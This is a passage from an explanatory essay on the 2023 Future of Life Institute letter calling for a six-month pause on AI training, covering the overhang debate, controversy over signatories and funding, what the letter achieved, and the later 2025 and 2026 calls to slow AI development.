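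2^(0.5/2.5) ≈ 1.15

A 15% gain is unlikely to worry anyone. The true overhang would be larger, because labs could also stockpile chips, raise money and test new ideas on small models during the pause. But they would have done most of this without a pause too, so the jump afterward would bring them roughly to where they would otherwise have been. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause but gets stronger with each added year, which is a problem for people who think six months is too short.

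A commenter on Belrose's essay who defended longer pauses agreed that stopping for a while and then removing every limit would make a sudden leap more likely, but said governments could instead raise the limit in steps. Belrose doubted that governments would manage an orderly exit, and thought a pause was unlikely to win enough international support in the first place. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a later reply in the same dispute, argues that an overhang does the most harm if labs can use it up much faster than AI would have advanced without a pause. The danger is smaller if building and training the new models takes a long time anyway.

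Belrose's other main argument was that safety researchers need strong models to study, and that a pause would confine them to GPT-4 and weaker systems. Belrose thought the field had produced mostly speculation before such models existed. Others in the debate thought some of the early theory had held up. In any case, GPT-4 was two weeks old when FLI released the letter, and researchers could have studied it for six months and still had more to learn.

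Some participants preferred to pause later. According to Alexander, a "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to work with, and would last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. Each month of delay would then produce more safety research. But someone would have to recognize the right moment in advance, and supporters admitted they might miss it. The FAQ came out months before this debate and does not answer the overhang argument.

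### The messengers

False signatures embarrassed the Future of Life Institute almost at once. The list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added names. By 31 March it vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. The false names were a poor start for a letter that asked others for verification, but they don't affect its argument.

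Elon Musk's part in the letter raised a question of motive. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on bad terms in 2018. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor that year, and Musk was also an outside adviser to FLI, according to Fox Business. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. This is a fair answer about who wrote the letter, but it doesn't rule out a donor's influence on the institute's priorities. Mitchell complained that the letter's account of AI served FLI's supporters.

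Critics also objected to FLI's philosophy. Axbom (2023) quotes the Stochastic Parrots researchers, who called FLI a "longtermist organization" and associated it with a future of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future, and the vast number of people who may live in it, is among the most important moral aims. Someone who holds it may rank a small risk of extinction above serious harm to people alive now. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres said that longtermists had helped create the problem by promoting advanced AI as humanity's savior, and had then become frightened by the speed of progress. Torres also noted that the letter ignored the low-paid Kenyan workers who had reviewed graphic material for ChatGPT.

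Bengio replied that he had signed a letter on a specific subject and was not bound by everything his fellow signatories believed. He disagreed with much longtermist writing and thought that distant risks should count for less the more uncertain they are, while harm to living people is much more tangible. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin was not personally worried about existential risk but signed because he wanted more experience with each model before companies raced to build the next. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon shared the concern about speed but asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing, as researchers argued over which demands to make.

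## What did the letter achieve?

Javorsky has given no known account of the letter's results. The closest is a comment on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in a discussion of concentrated power, that AI companies are "very much locked in" a race, which was also the letter's opening complaint. Javorsky suggested that governments could make AI companies liable for harm, limit how much compute each can use and set safety standards like those for medicines. The letter had called for liability rules and oversight of large pools of compute, so Javorsky evidently thought much of that work remained undone. Javorsky also expected it to get harder, because ordinary people lose leverage as AI systems become more capable.

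Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, assessed the letter's results six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI should slow down, and by that measure he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". The institute's newsletter that month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, also credits the letter with starting a conversation about existential risks, but says that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

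Tegmark's goal is easier to meet than the one the Future of Life Institute had announced in March, because the letter could achieve it even if no lab changed its plans. The institute's FAQ described its "central hope" as a pause during which the companies would work out how to proceed more safely. The two accounts are compatible, since people can hope for something they don't expect.

### Did the labs pause?

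The AI labs did not pause. When the six months ended, Google was about to release Gemini, and OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3 and was planning visual upgrades for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. The letter allowed improvements to GPT-4, and the power of an image generator is hard to compare with that of a language model. Gemini is the most likely of the three to have broken the pause, if it was more powerful than GPT-4 and Google trained it during those months.

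OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in that period, but it hadn't been training the model when the letter came out either, so this is poor evidence that the letter worked.

A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), judged in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had sped up, citing their vast investments in infrastructure for training larger systems. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety blamed competition and concluded that no appeal would get the labs to stop voluntarily. He told Analytics India Magazine, for its article *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, that society should instead build a "pause button" in advance, in case AI started to look much more dangerous.

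### Did anyone expect a pause?

Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, told a technology conference in France in June 2023, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. He said he had wanted to put his opinion on the record. By then the labs were clearly carrying on, so Musk and Tegmark could both have been understating what they had originally expected.

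Better evidence comes from interviews conducted mostly in April and May 2023, when a pause was still conceivable. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. The two students emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%). They spoke with 21 signatories in person or remotely, and the rest answered in writing.

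Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, some didn't want one, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

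People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast, and they hoped to reach developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had regulators in mind: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

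This small sample, mostly people FLI had approached in person, can't represent the tens of thousands who signed later. But it supports Tegmark's account of his expectations, since people close to the letter had the same expectations before the outcome was known. The signatures are therefore a better measure of worry about the speed of AI than of support for a six-month pause.

Many of these signatories also wanted a different conversation from the one FLI took credit for. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. If the letter mainly drew attention to existential risk, it served FLI's priorities better than theirs.

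### Public debate

Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that no pause had come about, but that the organizers might yet win the larger argument for slower development, partly because the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Two signatories made similar points to Analytics India Magazine. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, said the signatories had put the risks on the public agenda, and Michael Osborne of Oxford thought politicians could now discuss AI's harms more freely. Both had an interest in thinking so, but Häggström had been raising the subject for more than a decade and was well placed to notice a change.

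The polls that FLI and its allies cited suggest that many Americans were worried about AI in 2023, but not that the letter had worried them. Tegmark told Albergotti that two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause", without naming the poll. In Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), Aguirre said that 80% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added that two-thirds of American adults wanted regulation of generative AI. The figures measure different opinions, and someone can want regulation without wanting a pause. None of the three speakers gave the question's wording, the sample size or an earlier figure for comparison.

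Even a sharp rise between February and June 2023 would be hard to attribute to the letter, because too much else happened in those months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 15 days before the letter, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google that spring to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its statement on the risk of extinction.

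Hinton's case is especially strong evidence against crediting the letter with the whole change. He opposed the pause, telling NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here." His warning was big news because of who he was, and probably would have been even if FLI had never written anything.

Some of the later alarm also resembles the May statement more than the letter. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, referred to a possible risk of extinction from AI in her annual address. FLI's newsletter presents this as part of a wider shift in the debate. The May statement was about extinction, which none of the letter's four questions mentions by name.

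The letter still had some influence of its own. Fortune began its report on the May statement by reminding readers of "That A.I. Open Letter", evidently expecting them to remember it two months later. Google's Sundar Pichai, who refused to commit to a pause, said within days of the letter's release that its organizers had probably meant it "as a conversation starter." It did start a conversation, but nobody has a good way to separate its effect on later concern from the effects of GPT-4 and Hinton.

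Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the harm the letter did outweighed the attention it drew. He told Axios that the organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed. "It hurts the cause," he said.

### Policy

Among official bodies, the letter's effect on UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is the best documented. FLI accurately wrote in its FAQ that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. UNESCO opened its announcement, reprinted in Coordinates' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by citing the call for a pause by "over 1000 tech workers". It then asked countries to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence immediately.

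But UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted that recommendation in November 2021, and UNESCO said it "provides all the necessary safeguards." FLI wanted time to write safeguards because it believed they did not yet exist. UNESCO used the publicity to promote a solution it already had. Eight technology companies later agreed at a forum in Slovenia to apply the recommendation. UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, presents their agreement as the next step after the 2021 text.

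FLI has shown only that larger measures came after the letter. Its September 2023 statement lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, all "since then". Aguirre's March 2024 article adds President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety; and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Aguirre applauded these measures but did not claim that the letter had caused them.

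That caution was sensible. The AI Act was under way before the letter, and FLI had already supported it, so the letter could at most have influenced later drafts. It is more plausible that the letter influenced the American and British measures, since those governments acted after months of public alarm that it had helped cause. But the May statement and Altman's appearance before the Senate came in the same months, and a government worried about GPT-4 had reasons to act without any letter.

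These measures correspond to milder items in the letter, such as testing and oversight, and none of them paused AI training. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in FLI's September statement of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Aguirre told Axios that the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies were "not nearly up to the task", and he hoped for US legislation in 2024.

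Congress passed no general AI law that year, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI Act has lasted longer. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Of the measures on FLI's list, it is the most substantial and the least influenced by the letter.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The 2023 letter had "no impact on the pace of the industry," according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The article reports that FLI tried again in October 2025 with a different request, when more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it.

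The new statement called for a ban that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas a lab could have waited out the letter's six-month pause in 2023 and then resumed training. The letter made developers' confidence the test. The new statement's requirement of public support was stricter than anything in the letter, because the public could withhold consent even from a perfectly safe system.

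In another way the statement was less demanding. The letter would have stopped the next generation of models at once, while the statement left companies free to build stronger systems as long as they weren't developing superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who signed both, said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The narrower request is easier to support but harder to apply, because no one can identify the training run at which work on superintelligence begins. The letter at least used a known model, GPT-4, as its threshold.

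The change did bring in Hinton, who had rejected the pause. He signed along with Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, who had all signed the 2023 letter, and newcomers such as Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement clearly grew out of the letter, because the same organization published both and recruited many of the same people.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

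The next calls came from people inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The pause letter had about as many signatures on its first morning, but the 2026 signatories worked in the industry that would have to slow down.

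Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

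Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period is much shorter than the six months the letter called for. But it would recur with each big advance, so two or three waits would add up to about six months. The testing and government oversight in his plan also resemble the governance measures the letter proposed. The employees' request is closer to Hendrycks's pause button, since they wanted governments to develop the means of slowing AI down before deciding when to use them.

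The evidence for a connection is mostly that the later statements resemble the 2023 letter. Musk supported both the letter and Amodei's call, but he had warned about AI for years before either. Altman had criticized the letter, and neither he nor Amodei is known to have said that it changed his mind. The employees had a more immediate reason to act, because AI had begun to automate their own work, which the letter did not discuss. They might well have written the same thing without the 2023 letter.

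The letter could have helped indirectly by making it respectable to demand a slower pace, which was Tegmark's stated aim, but that would be hard to prove or disprove. The events of 2026 count against Hoffman's warning. Even if the letter damaged its organizers' credibility with developers, more than a thousand developers and the heads of the leading labs still asked for a slower pace that year.

When world leaders at the United Nations also urged restraint in September 2026, the Future of Life Institute welcomed their support for pacing and coordination but said the situation required "practical solutions."
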